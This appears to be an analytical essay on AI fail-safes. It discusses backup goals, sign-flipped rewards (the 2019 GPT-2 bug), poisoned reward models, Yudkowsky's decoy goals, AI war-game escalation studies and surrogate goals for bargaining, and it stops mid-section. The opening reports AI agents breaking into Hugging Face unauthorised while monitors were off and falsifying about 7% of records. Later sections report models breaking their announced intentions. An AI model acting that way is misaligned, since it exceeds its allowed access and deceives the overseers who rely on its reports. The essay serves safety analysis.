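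A backup goal can take over when nothing is wrong. Suppose a company checks 1,000 systems once a day, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. That would produce about 37 false alarms a year, perhaps far more than the number of real failures. False alarms are tolerable if the backup only makes an AI stop and ask for help, but they could be dangerous if the AI is running a hospital's equipment or if the backup gives a powerful system a new goal. Someone could also set off the alarm deliberately to disrupt the system.

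The opposite error, in which the backup goal doesn't take over when it should, may be worse, and the July incident shows how it can happen. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors of the agents' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR also found small falsifications in about 7% of the agent records it evaluated, and a backup goal that relies on such records might not be triggered.

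Finally, an advocate may use common failures to justify a fail-safe that would do nothing about them. The Hugging Face incident makes it easier to argue for almost any safety measure, so advocates should explain at what point their particular measure would have changed what happened. Training agents to stop when a task is impossible might have helped early on, since many of them were stuck on tasks that no model had solved. It is much less clear that a small wage would have helped, because the agents were trying to get a passing score. A backup goal that takes over only after a lasting escape would probably never have come into play. A dummy goal would not have been an obvious improvement either, since the agents already had a narrow goal unrelated to sentient beings, and the harm came from how they pursued it.

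## Judging safeguards against an AI that pursues the reverse of its goal

In 2019, a programming error at OpenAI led a language model to learn to write the worst text it could, by the standards of the people rating it (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

They were training a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. Paid labellers saw four possible continuations at a time and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores text by how much people are likely to prefer it. They then trained the language model to maximise

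R = r − β log(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from ordinary language, and β sets its size. Without the penalty, the model finds nonsense that happens to score well. One such sample consists largely of the word "easily".

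A revision of the code then reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The penalty probably changed sign twice, once on its own and once with the whole formula, so it still worked as intended. The model therefore kept writing natural English while training pushed it toward the lowest score from the reward model. The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening text was innocent.

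The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers halt a production line, so that any labeller could stop a training run that was going wrong.

The model could only write text, so the consequences were minor. But the case shows that a system with a reversed goal can still be competent, and that a description of what to avoid can guide such a system towards it.

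### Later reversals

Later research mostly concerns deliberate reversals and errors in part of the data. In the clearest experiment, Puri and Prakash (2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*) further trained two leading reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. They then tested the models on eight kinds of advice, including legal advice and home safety. Before this training, one of the models never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer about 88% of the time if the training was medical and about 98% if it was financial.

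A general benchmark would hardly have revealed the change. This model's overall score fell by only about 5 points, from 83.8 to 79.0 or 78.5, and was still higher than the other model's score before retraining. But the reversal was far from complete. On broader questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the retrained versions preferred the harmful answer only 17% and 37% of the time on average, so a model that has learned to prefer bad advice doesn't necessarily prefer the worst possible world.

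Accidental reversals of individual labels are common. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls them "ubiquitous" in human feedback. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers flagged as suspect 25% of the labels in one well-known set of human preferences and 20% in another. Training on both sets worked better after they reversed those labels, which suggests that they corrected more errors than they introduced. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a task that asked for the topic of a text, where the label favoured a long answer full of mistakes over a short, correct one.

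Training methods can tolerate many reversed labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that when 10% to 30% of the labels were reversed, its method produced a model that won 53% to 55% of comparisons against one trained by a standard method on clean labels. But such methods probably offer little protection if every label is reversed, because the labels would then agree with one another and none would stand out.

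### Keeping a design away from the worst outcomes

In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky develops his proposal to keep AI designs far from any that would seek the worst outcomes. If V is a complete and accurate measure of what people value, an AI that maximises V is very close in design to one that maximises −V.

A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34, and we accept that and try to prevent the error. Yudkowsky thinks trying to prevent the error may also be the best we can do about extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. But an AI needs fairly specific information to aim at a fate worse than death, and designers may be able to leave that information out.

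His first idea is to add a decoy. The AI's goal becomes U = V + W, where W gives an enormous penalty to something harmless that nobody would otherwise make, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If a stray particle reverses the sign of U, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which kills everyone but doesn't torture anyone. Anyone who wanted to extort the AI would also threaten to make the paper. This idea is closely related to surrogate goals.

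Yudkowsky then explains why this wouldn't work. An AI that can modify itself or build a successor might notice that the pieces of paper it wants to avoid would never exist if its own goal didn't mention them. The best way to prevent them would be to delete W from the successor's goal, which would also remove the protection.

A possible repair is to have W penalise an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep W. The designers would have to make the event easy to prevent, or the AI would neglect everything else to stop it. They would also need a penalty large enough to outweigh torture if the sign were reversed. It isn't obvious that anyone could meet both conditions in a system that learns and changes.

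For early systems, Yudkowsky prefers the more fundamental solution of building a limited AI that carries out particular tasks and never represents human values in full, least of all the part about fates worse than death. It would avoid any large effects on the world except those its operators had approved. Reversing its goal wouldn't identify torture as a target, because nothing in the goal would distinguish torture from other large effects. So developers shouldn't try to teach an early system everything that people value.

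*corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a later text written as fiction, makes the same recommendation for any powerful system that people have to build in a hurry. It adds that the system should score every outcome between 0 and 1, so that even the worst outcome doesn't count as vastly worse than ordinary failures. It also advises against letting the system model other minds in detail.

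*The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) argues that the better developers align a model with our values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to give it opposing values.

### A toy case

Some invented scores show what a decoy can and can't do. Suppose a good future scores 1,000 on V, extinction 0 and torture −1,000. The decoy objects score 0 on V, because making them leaves nobody alive, and −10,000 on W. The AI picks the outcome with the highest score.

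| Outcome | Intended goal, V + W | Everything reversed, −V − W | Only V reversed, −V + W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torture | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decoy objects | −10,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 |

If its goal is intact, the AI chooses the good future. If the whole goal is reversed, it makes decoys, because they then score 10,000 and torture scores only 1,000. But if only V is reversed, W still penalizes decoys, so the AI chooses torture.

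The second kind of error may be at least as likely as the first. Developers could write W by hand but train a reward model on people's judgements to obtain V. Reversed labels would then affect V but not W. Puri and Prakash's experiment shows that a reward model can learn reversed preferences from a small amount of data.

The table also assumes that the AI can produce only one of these outcomes. If the reversed AI could finish making decoys with resources left over, it would have a reason to torture people as well, so a decoy has to be something it never finishes making.

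Another construction, suggested in online discussions of the problem, needs no decoy. Let X be a trivial switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1, and let V range from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The AI maximises X × V, so it sets X to 1 and brings about the best outcome. If an error makes it minimise X × V, it sets X to −1 and brings about the same outcome, for a score of −1. This construction has the same weakness as the decoy, because an error inside V that gave the worst outcome a score of 1 and the best a score of 0 would still lead to the worst outcome.

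A shared label limits the damage from that error too. Suppose labelers give death and every fate worse than death the same label, "bad", with a score of −1,000. After a reversal, extinction and torture both score 1,000, so the AI has no reason to prefer torture and might choose whichever is easier. That would often be killing everyone, because keeping people alive takes resources, but the reversed goal doesn't rule out torture.

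The AI might also learn the difference from something other than the labels. Arbital acknowledges that a simple error could still lead such a system to people's real values. The concern is greater for today's language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human writing before anyone labels an example, and so already have plenty of information about what people dread. That doesn't mean they would seek it, but a system trained to avoid "bad" outcomes might treat torture as a worse case of the same thing, even though no example was labeled that way.

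### Would anyone notice?

The main sceptical argument is that nobody would release a system that did the exact opposite of what they wanted. In the discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the participant who put the chance at less than one in a million said he had made sign errors many times, and that the system had usually just failed to learn. He also argued that a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would behave badly long before it could deceive anyone, because it would need time to learn the skills that deception takes.

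There are other reasons to expect a milder failure. A reversed goal leads to the worst outcome only if the AI has an accurate description of what people value, so nearly everything else in the system has to work correctly. Many sign errors affect a part of the system other than its goal. For instance, developers sometimes give a system a bonus for trying new strategies. Reversing that bonus would probably leave the system stuck with strategies it has already tried, rather than lead it to torture people.

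These arguments are good for a system that starts from nothing, but they apply less well to one that is already capable when training on the reversed goal begins. GPT-2 could write fluent English before the reversed training started, which is partly why the result was striking. Developers still usually give advanced models general training on text first and train them on rewards later. The same sceptic accepted that the error was possible if developers gave a literal goal to a system that already knew a great deal, although he seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Current models are somewhere between his two cases.

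Detection can also be slow. Ziegler and colleagues report that when they collected labels during training, they often discovered drops in the quality of the labellers' work only after a run had finished, sometimes well after. Large training runs are expensive, which gives companies a reason to keep them going overnight. The Hugging Face incident showed that even a leading developer may not have its monitors running when it needs them.

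The best reply is that errors can arise after release. Suppose a deployed AI keeps learning from users' ratings, and a database records a good answer as 1 and a bad answer as 0. A programmer swaps the two codes but forgets to update the program that trains the AI. Every later rating pushes the AI in the wrong direction. Tests before release can't catch this error because it doesn't exist yet.

Even then, users would probably notice and complain, and the company could stop the updates. The error becomes a catastrophe only if the AI changes faster than people respond, or is capable enough to hide the change or resist correction. Continuous learning makes a reversal after release more plausible, but it doesn't make a catastrophe likely.

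### Cheap checks

Developers can use three inexpensive safeguards: testing the sign of a goal before training, monitoring the system during training and after release, and giving death and worse fates the same label.

A sign test can be simple. Suppose a working reward model picks the better of two answers 90% of the time when the right choice is obvious, and a reversed one does so 10% of the time. If a developer tries 20 independent pairs and rejects any model that gets fewer than half right, a reversed model has about a 1 in 140,000 chance of passing. The test has to cover the areas where the model will be used, since a model can score well overall and still have a reversed preference in one area. It also has to cover the whole training process. The 2019 error was in the code, so the reward model might have passed. The developers would have found the problem if they had checked after a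 few minutes of training whether the language model's text was becoming more positive.

A full reversal of an AI's goal seems rare, but it has happened at a leading company, and reversed individual labels are common. For an estimate with ordinary numbers, suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of wasting a $20 million training run on a reversed goal.

If the checks catch nine errors in ten, they lower that chance by 0.9 percentage points, which is thousands of times a floor of one in a million.

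**What is that worth?** Counting only the wasted money, the average saving is

0.01 × 0.9 × $20 million = $180,000 a year.

A few test questions and an automatic stop might cost $50,000 a year, mostly in staff time. On these invented figures, the checks are worth buying even for a company that thinks an s-risk is impossible. They would also catch tampering with reward models downloaded from public sites, which many developers use.

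The risk that these checks backfire is minor. A false alarm delays a run, and a passed test may make people less alert to subtler errors that a sign test can't detect. The sceptic in the online discussion thought that urging programmers to guard against this scenario would mostly convince them that people who worry about AI risk are crazy, which would do more harm than the checks did good. The simplest way to avoid this is to recommend the checks as quality control, which is reason enough to run them.

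The case for a shared label is different, because the label would have saved no money in 2019. It might make labelling slightly easier, since people often disagree about fine distinctions. The researchers themselves agreed on the best of four continuations only about 60% of the time. But the label's main purpose is to make torture less likely after a reversal. If the label has almost no downside, that is reason enough to choose it over an equally useful alternative.

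Treating death and worse fates alike has drawbacks in some systems, however. A reader of the Arbital article objects that such an AI would have no preference between them if it had to choose. The reader also imagines a severely ill patient who begs to die. An AI that advises on end-of-life care has to distinguish death from prolonged agony, so giving both the same label would make it worse at its job. An AI that designs computer chips doesn't need to make this distinction.

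### The cost of not teaching an AI human values

The demand that early systems not learn human values in full is much harder to justify. It might prevent developers from building some of the most useful products, and it isn't clear how they could comply. Another reader of the same article points out that values are mostly comparative. To learn that people value being free of pain, a system has to compare that state with being in pain, so it seems to learn what people dread along with what they want.

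We can apply the four questions to a restriction that succeeds. The table uses Kokotajlo's earlier and later estimates of the risk and the sceptic's upper limit, which was for extinction. Suppose developers already use the cheap checks and these remove nine tenths of the risk. The restriction then removes half of what remains, or a twentieth of the original risk. As before, the capped benefit is based on a value of $1 million for protecting each of the 8 billion people alive.

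| Original risk | Difference made by the restriction | Capped benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 60,000 | $133 billion |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 600,000 | $13 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 20 million | $400 million |

If the restriction costs AI companies and their customers $50 billion, it passes only at the highest of these risks. At 1 in 30,000, it is just above the one-in-a-million floor, but its benefit is about a quarter of its cost. Its supporters could make it pass by counting lasting torment as ten times as bad as death, which raises the benefit to $133 billion. At one in a million, the restriction fails the floor, however heavily torment is weighted.

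In this calculation, almost all the benefit comes from the extreme outcome. At best, the restriction makes a reversed AI more likely to kill everyone than to torture them, so even the $1 million per person measures only how much worse torture is than death. The restriction doesn't prevent extinction, and a sign test is a cheaper way to avoid wasting a training run.

Another argument for a similar restriction doesn't depend on torture. In an interview with Wilbin, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes giving AIs no values of their own. They would defer entirely to their operators and be indifferent to being shut down. Harms thinks that any broader preferences, even ones we share, would become distorted as an AI repeatedly improved itself, and could eventually lead to a violent takeover. If he is right, the restriction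 could save the people alive today, and its capped benefit could be far larger than the table shows. But the case would then depend on how often the restriction would prevent a takeover, which would need a separate estimate.

According to Wilbin, no AI company is working on this strategy, and most people in the field are trying to do the opposite by giving AIs good values. Companies would therefore have to change course, and it is very hard to estimate what that would take. The change could also make deliberate torture easier even if it made accidental torture less likely, because an AI with no values of its own would not object to a cruel operator's orders.

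## Judging measures that keep AI conflicts from escalating

An AI with a sound goal and a well-meaning operator can still do great harm if it gets into a conflict with another AI. The two sides may end up fighting even if both would have preferred almost any agreement.

### How bargaining fails

Suppose two AI systems negotiate over a resource, and a fight would destroy half of it and leave each side with a quarter. Both sides would do better with a 60–40, 50–50 or 40–60 split than by fighting, but each prefers the split that favours it. DiGiovanni and colleagues discuss such bargaining problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Greater intelligence may not solve these problems, because two clever negotiators can still disagree about what is fair, and each gains by appearing unable to back down.

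AI systems may be better than people at making themselves unable to back down. For example, an AI could hand over a negotiation to another program whose instructions the other side can inspect. This could help two AIs cooperate, since each could promise to cooperate only if the other has made the same promise. But it also allows the case described earlier, where two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% before either learns what the other has done.

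Two AIs may not be able to avoid conflict by each promising to lower its demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains that an opponent who sees this promise can exploit it by demanding more, so each AI has a reason not to make it.

A failed threat can also leave both sides worse off. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave the local market. She tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves. She would rather not buy the advertisements, which are useful to her only as a threat. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

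A powerful AI could instead threaten to create suffering, so a failed negotiation could lead to an s-risk. But a war that killed many people would be terrible even if it didn't lead to an s-risk.

### What language models do in war games

Rivera and colleagues ran an early study of this kind in 2024, using simulated conflicts between invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results for five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated early in the simulations, though peaceful actions were still more common and violent or nuclear ones were rare. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

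Companies have since replaced those models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a simulation called Project Kahn, where the models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Players had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was accidental.

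Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, and these signals include alerts and demonstrations that don't involve using a weapon. Press reports of this figure need some care because they describe it differently. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, while King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* says they threatened nuclear strikes in 95%.

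Two other results are more relevant to bargaining. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. Threats also rarely worked, as the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

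We can infer little from these figures about how often AI systems would start real wars. There were only 21 games, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. The players also had assigned personalities, and one of the two leaders was tolerant of risk. Every game ended with a winner, though most people would say a nuclear war has none.

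Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less use of nuclear weapons in a larger study. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how the prompt described the danger. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

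The answers were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31% of the time) than when they advised the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect sensible strategy.

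This study is also limited, because each scenario required a single multiple-choice answer, so no crisis could build up over several turns, and because it had no human answers for comparison. The options also left out much of what negotiators do. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

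The rate of nuclear use ranges from under 2% to 86%, depending on the model and the set-up. I think we can conclude that current models sometimes escalate in ways that are hard to predict, but we can't use either study to estimate the probability of a war between AI systems. Such a war would also require somebody to give those systems control over weapons, or at least to follow their advice. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

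### How a surrogate goal works

A surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless when someone carries them out, rather than to prevent them from being made. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea, a decoy against sign flips.

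In Alice and Bob's case, it would work as follows.

1. Before any threat, Bob gives his agent an extra goal, which is to prevent Alice from burning her own money. The agent now treats her burning $100 as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on negative advertisements.
2. Alice learns about this goal and has good reason to believe it is real.
3. She threatens to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market. The threat costs her as much as the original one would and is as likely to work.
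4. If the agent gives in, the result is the same as before. If it refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

Some invented numbers show how much this could be worth. Suppose giving in to a demand costs the target 10, and the target gives in 70% of the time. Otherwise the threatener carries out the threat, which does 100 worth of harm. The target's expected loss is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37.

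With a harmless surrogate, it is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The threatener's expected gain is the same in both cases. If she gains 10 when the target gives in and loses 5 when she carries out a threat, her expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5.

This leaves Alice indifferent between the two threats, so she might still choose the advertisements. Bob could give her a small reason not to by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. DiGiovanni prefers instead to have the agent care slightly more about the surrogate, so that a threat against it works equally well with slightly fewer resources. A larger saving in resources could persuade a threatener who isn't completely sure that the surrogate goal is real.

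Bob could instead instruct his agent never to give in. That might deter Alice, but it would hurt him if she carried out the threat anyway, and it would give her a reason to oppose the arrangement. A surrogate goal doesn't have this problem. But it leaves extortion as profitable as before, which many people would dislike.

A surrogate goal also works only against harm that someone threatens because the target dislikes it. If an AI attacks a city because it wants the land, there is no threat to redirect.

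### Other safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off. It is called "safe" because this holds whatever the parties' original strategies were, so they don't have to know how the negotiation would otherwise have gone or agree on what result would be fair.

DiGiovanni describes another example, in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so they can't both be met, and B would set off the device.

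Each AI could instead adopt a program that makes the same demand as before, but adds a step if the other AI has adopted the same kind of program. If the demands are incompatible, both propose that each side may try to take over, but without using doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they take effect. The outcome is still bad, but both AIs prefer it to the original one.

Both sides could also simulate a war and accept the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

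### The 2026 experiment

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow the same surrogate goal as in Bob's case, which was to prevent people from burning money.

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tries to sell a restaurant owner a listing in its directory. In the original version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would have cost. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

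The researchers compared four methods.

- **Simple prompting** explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to respond to surrogate threats as it previously responded to the original ones.
- **A three-step method** splits up the task. The model first decides whether there is a surrogate threat. If there is, a separate prompt asks it to rewrite the threat as the corresponding ordinary one, and another prompt asks it to respond to the rewritten version.
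- **A variant of the three-step method** uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate prompts are important because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. In the last step of the three-step method, the model sees only an ordinary threat.

The researchers asked for 20 responses to each threat and calculated how often the model gave in. They then compared its rate for surrogate threats with its original rate for ordinary threats. If a model originally gave in to the threat to spread rumours 14 times out of 20, it should give in to the threat to burn money about 14 times out of 20. Giving in less often would count as a failure, even though that might seem better for the restaurant owner.

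They also checked for side effects. A model with this surrogate goal might try to prevent money from burning even when nobody has made a threat, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes in protest. So the researchers wrote 1,216 more cases in which money might burn for other reasons, and measured how much each method changed the model's behaviour.

| Method | Match with original responses to threats | Approximate change in the 1,216 non-threat cases |
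|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned first, over 10 if it didn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on general tests of ability. Simple prompting did worse on both. It substantially lowered some of Claude 3 Opus's test scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but didn't hurt GPT-4's. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method is best overall.

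These results show that a fairly simple method can produce the right pattern of responses, but the models are old. The study appeared in April 2026, two years after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and the other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

Before the test could begin, the researchers also had to write more elaborate instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour from these models. By default, some tended never to give in to any threat, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to follow. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

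The most important gap is that the tests had no real threatener. Each model read a description of a threat and either gave in or didn't. Nobody tested whether another AI would find the surrogate goal credible and threaten that instead. Real conflicts also allow responses besides giving in or refusing. Bob might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, and it isn't clear what his agent should do in the corresponding case where Alice burns money.

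### Why agents might refuse

A scheme can make everyone better off even if some parties have no reason to join it. DiGiovanni identifies three worries. The other side might accept the scheme but then bargain harder because conflict has become less damaging. It might refuse the scheme and bargain harder against those who accept it. Or both sides might want a scheme but insist on different ones, so they would have to bargain over which to use.

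The 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives demanding conditions under which agents avoid all three. The agents must commit at the same time, they must not expect those who accept to be punished by those who refuse, and they must be able to check how the other side's program would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni thinks the result may hold even if the agents don't commit at the same time, but has yet to confirm this.

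Trust may be especially hard to establish. In Payne's games, the models did what they had announced only about 70% of the time on average. Claude usually kept its word when little was at stake, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. A rival that had seen this would have little reason to believe Claude if it simply said it had a surrogate goal, and would probably want to inspect the system.

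**Higher demands** are the main way these schemes could backfire. Car insurance may make some people drive less carefully, and a scheme that makes conflict cheaper may make some AIs demand more. In the earlier example, suppose the threatener now demands 30 instead of 10, and the target gives in half the time. If every threat is harmless when carried out, the target loses 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is still better than 37. But suppose some threateners don't trust the surrogate and carry out the original threat. If f is the share of executed threats that do real harm, the expected loss is

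0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × f × 100 = 15 + 50f.

This is more than 37 once f is above 0.44. The target would then have been better off without the scheme.

Threats could also become more common. If the target loses 7 per threat instead of 37, it is better off overall only if the number of threats grows by less than a factor of about five.

One possible rule is that an agent must make the same demands whether or not the other side uses the scheme. DiGiovanni points out that this may be too weak. An AI could demand 60% from everyone because it expects most opponents to use the scheme, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that its opponent wouldn't. It would satisfy the rule but still be more likely to end up in a real conflict with an opponent that doesn't use the scheme.

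The target may misbehave as well. In an example from online discussions of these schemes, bandits ambush a caravan. If the bandits are armed, the caravan does best to hand over some goods, since each side then gains 3, whereas each would lose 2 in a fight. The bandits might instead come unarmed because the caravan has promised to treat them as if they were armed. If the caravan keeps its promise, each side gains 4. But if it has secretly told its guards to resist, it gains 9 and the bandits lose 1. Bandits who foresee this have a good reason to keep their weapons.

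Even without intending to cheat, the merchant might over several years come to prefer guards who resist more often, because resisting has become less dangerous. Defenders of these schemes reply that contracts can sometimes prevent this. For example, two companies could each pay their lawyers as if the surrogate losses were real, so that the lawyers gain nothing by ignoring them. That seems right for a single negotiation, but a company could still hire more aggressive lawyers in the first place.

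When an AI adopts a surrogate goal may therefore matter. An AI that adopts one before deciding what to demand has something to lose from threats against that goal, so it has less reason to be reckless. But if it sets its demands first, knowing that a successor will have the surrogate goal, it can demand more at little risk to itself.

Another objection is that the same methods could help people who shouldn't cooperate. Competing companies, for example, might use them to avoid a price war at their customers' expense.

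### Applying the four questions

Measures against war between AI systems are, in one respect, clearly easier to justify than measures against many of the other failures considered so far, because the victims would include people alive today. Ordinary moral views count those people fully, whether or not digital minds can suffer.

A more serious difficulty is how much difference the programme makes. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without its researchers' help. This makes sense, since the schemes benefit everyone who uses them. The programme therefore helps only in the remaining cases, where early AIs or their developers would otherwise have made the schemes impossible by mistake.

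Let p be the chance of a catastrophic conflict between AIs if nobody uses such a scheme, s the share of those conflicts that a scheme would defuse, a the chance that AIs would adopt one anyway, and m the share of the remaining cases in which the programme leads them to adopt one. The difference made is

p × s × (1 − a) × m.

All the numbers in this table are invented. A scheme is assumed to defuse half of the conflicts, and the programme to succeed in a tenth of the rest.

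| Chance of adoption anyway | Difference made if p is 1 in 100 | Difference made if p is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 99.9% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |

With a floor of one in a million, the programme passes in both columns if the chance of adoption is 90%, but only in the first column if it is 99%. The Center calls adoption likely but arguably not "overwhelmingly likely", which suggests a figure nearer to 90% than to 99.9%. But it doesn't give a number, and anyone who funds this work should ask for one.

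Suppose the programme lowers the chance of war by 1 in 200,000 and the war would kill 100 million people. The programme then saves 500 lives in expectation. At $1 million per life, the capped benefit is $500 million. For the donor who could save a life from malaria for $2,000, the limit is $1 million. That is more than the Center's $400,000 fundraising target for 2026, but less than the $4 million needed for ten years at that rate. If the programme lowers the chance of war by 1 in 20,000, the donor's limit rises to $10 million and ten years of work would be worth funding.

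### Keeping the option open

Some measures cost little and don't change how any AI bargains. For example, a government that uses language models to prepare advice on crises can test them with and without deadlines, and ask each question several times. Payne's and Jensen's results are a good reason to run these tests. They are worth their cost for ordinary military reasons, whether or not anyone believes that AIs will one day fight each other.

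Most of the Center's own plans are similarly inexpensive. Its researchers want to find out, possibly through simulations such as Project Kahn, when current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. They also want to give AI companies a short list of mistakes to avoid and to include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in training data. DiGiovanni admits that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of cases, and that evidence from today's models may not apply to later ones.

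The Center warns that even its own work could backfire by making AIs delay commitments that would have supported a scheme, which is one reason it concentrates on narrow and obvious mistakes. I think this risk is small as long as the work consists of testing and explanation.

One of DiGiovanni's examples would take little effort but is harder to defend. Developers may want to forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. He suggests an exception that lets the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't consult any humans, for instance because a war has wiped them out. If everyone is already dead, the exception can't help people alive today, so its supporters have to rely on the value of future minds. It could help living people if a war had only cut off communications. But a misaligned AI might also try to exploit the exception. DiGiovanni thinks the added risk would be minimal,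 and I would want that tested before a company adopted the exception.

Giving deployed AIs surrogate goals is a much larger step. Developers would have to show that rivals believe the AIs have these goals, that neither side raises its demands, and that the AIs behave normally when nobody is threatening them. The 2026 experiment provides some evidence on the last point, in models several generations old, and none on the other two. The benefits could be large, as the fall from 37 to 7 suggests, but if there is a realistic chance that either side would raise its demands, surrogate goals could do more harm than good. For now, the case for funding tests and research is considerably stronger than the case for changing how AIs bargain.

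## Whether a justified measure should also come first

A sign test that costs $50,000 a year and saves $180,000 is worth buying, because its benefits exceed its cost. But a foundation can't conclude from this that it should spend its next million dollars on sign tests, let alone take that million from work on preventing human extinction. A measure deserves more resources if the next dollar spent on it would do more good than that dollar does in its current use. It should take priority over reducing extinction risk only if it does more good per dollar than the best work on extinction.

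The claim about resources doesn't require astronomical stakes. Gloor argues that work on fail-safe measures is neglected, and with fewer than 50 people in the field, the first few projects may well be unusually productive. But if people fund the best projects first, each later one does less good, so eventually the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

### What priority over extinction requires

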